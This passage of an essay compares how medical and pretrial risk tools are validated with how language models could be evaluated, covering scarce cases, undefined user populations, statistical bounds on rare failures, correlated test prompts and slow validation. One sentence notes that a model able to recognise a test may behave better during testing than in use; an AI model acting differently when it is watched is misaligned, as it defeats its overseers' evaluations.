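The main difficulty is getting enough cases. The Pretrial Pilot Program began with 134,253 assessed bookings but had 23,353 left after excluding people who stayed in jail and cases that were still open. Eight of the local samples fell short of the minimum of 200. Modoc County's 226 assessments produced four usable cases. A small county, like a small hospital, has to pool its data with others or wait for years.

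A three-year cycle would also be too slow for a language model, because the supplier can replace it at any time. Mukundan and colleagues would instead require a new test whenever the model, the people it is used on, or the workflow changes, and would name in advance who can suspend it.

### No single outcome and no defined population

A sepsis model predicts one outcome for one kind of patient, but developers deliberately build general-purpose models for unspecified uses. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to say what a test should measure. Mukundan and colleagues add that nobody can justify an average score for "all conversations", because there is no good reason to think future conversations will resemble the ones in the test.

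The best approach is to evaluate a specific use of a model rather than the model as a whole. A law firm that uses a language model to summarise leases, for example, knows which documents the model will receive and can decide what counts as a serious omission. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow like this may have a population that testers can sample. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with the uses where errors do most harm, such as those in medicine, law, education and finance. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept a modest claim about a specific task when the evidence can't support a general one.

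This doesn't solve the problem for a public chatbot. Its developer could sample real conversations, which would at least describe current use and improve on some existing tests. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. But ordinary conversations include few serious attacks, so the developer would learn little from a sample about the worst misuse.

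### Severe failures are rare

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
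|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% |

Observing no failures in 3,000 trials puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. A service that handles a million requests a day could have a failure rate just under that bound and fail almost a thousand times a day.

The limit is also too low if the trials resemble each other. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the rest safely too. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, n prompts are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 880 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%. A hundred messages from one expert, each based on the last reply, count as only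 one trial.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested. A test of three thousand single questions in English provides no bound for long conversations or for questions in Portuguese. A model that can recognise a test may also behave better during testing than in ordinary use, so a clean result can be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

This objection is correct, but only for rare failures. For a failure rate of 1%, about 300 trials without a failure are enough, and most public safety benchmarks are larger than that. For much rarer failures, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and say openly that it can't answer the question. A skilled red team with a known success rate can provide more evidence per trial. Testers can also count milder failures of the same kind, which happen more often, but they then have to argue that the mild failures predict the severe ones.

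Medicine cannot reliably find rare harms before release either. Weidinger and colleagues cite myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid-19 vaccination. A US database of reported side effects helped to reveal it once the vaccines were in wide use, and health authorities issued a warning and changed their dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. AI companies and their customers could similarly report serious incidents to a shared database. Such a database would detect harm only after it had happened, so it would be a poor safeguard against failures that are catastrophic the first time they occur.

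### Validation is slow, and medicine neglects it

Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model came out in 2022, and the validation at four health systems appeared in 2026. A language model might be replaced several times in that period, so a similar study would describe a product that nobody uses anymore.

Part of this delay is avoidable. The Multnomah report appeared in January 2026 and used data up to 1 December 2025. The slow part was waiting for court cases to close. A test whose answers are known in advance avoids that wait, and a tester who has kept the cases, rules and software can repeat it on a new version within days. Some versions also need less scrutiny than others. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level of access may be enough for a minor update, and would reserve the highest for models whose abilities have jumped. The objection is strongest for harms that take years to appear,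 such as a tutor's effect on what students remember.

Another objection is that doctors and hospitals often don't follow the practices recommended here for other fields. More than half of the heart models in the largest registry had no published external test, and few hospitals re-evaluate their tools. If doctors and hospitals find these practices too expensive, software companies may well too. In 2022, running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 language models cost $38,000 in fees alone, even though two companies waived theirs.

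But most of the neglected practices were voluntary. In California, a legal deadline led to validations of four tools, covering every county with enough cases. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar argument about cars, where compulsory standards and regular government testing led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tires by the early 1980s. A law can't help where there are too few cases to validate a tool, as in Modoc County. The California validations also tested only whether the scores predict outcomes, not whether judges who use them make better decisions.

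### Which practices survive

The answer depends mainly on how narrowly the institution has defined the system's use.

| Practice | Score for one outcome, as in courts or lending | General-purpose model with one fixed task | General-purpose model open to any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, with deeper access and testers whose success rate is known |
| Outcomes fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Only for failures that someone has named |
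| Sites reported separately | Yes | Yes, by workplace | Partly, by language or type of user |
| Reporting guideline | Yes, TRIPOD+AI with few changes | Yes, with version and settings added | Yes, with the limits of the test stated |
| Silent trial | Yes, but outcomes may be missing for people refused | Only if the input doesn't depend on earlier replies | No |
| Repeated local checks | Yes, with pooled data for small sites | Yes, at every change of version | Partly, with incident reports for rare harms |

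Choosing the outcome measure before testing and reporting the test in full are the easiest practices to adopt, because they need no new data or special access to the model. A developer could do both for its next release. Independent testing and separate results for each workplace take longer to arrange, because they depend on contracts and on records that many organisations don't yet keep.
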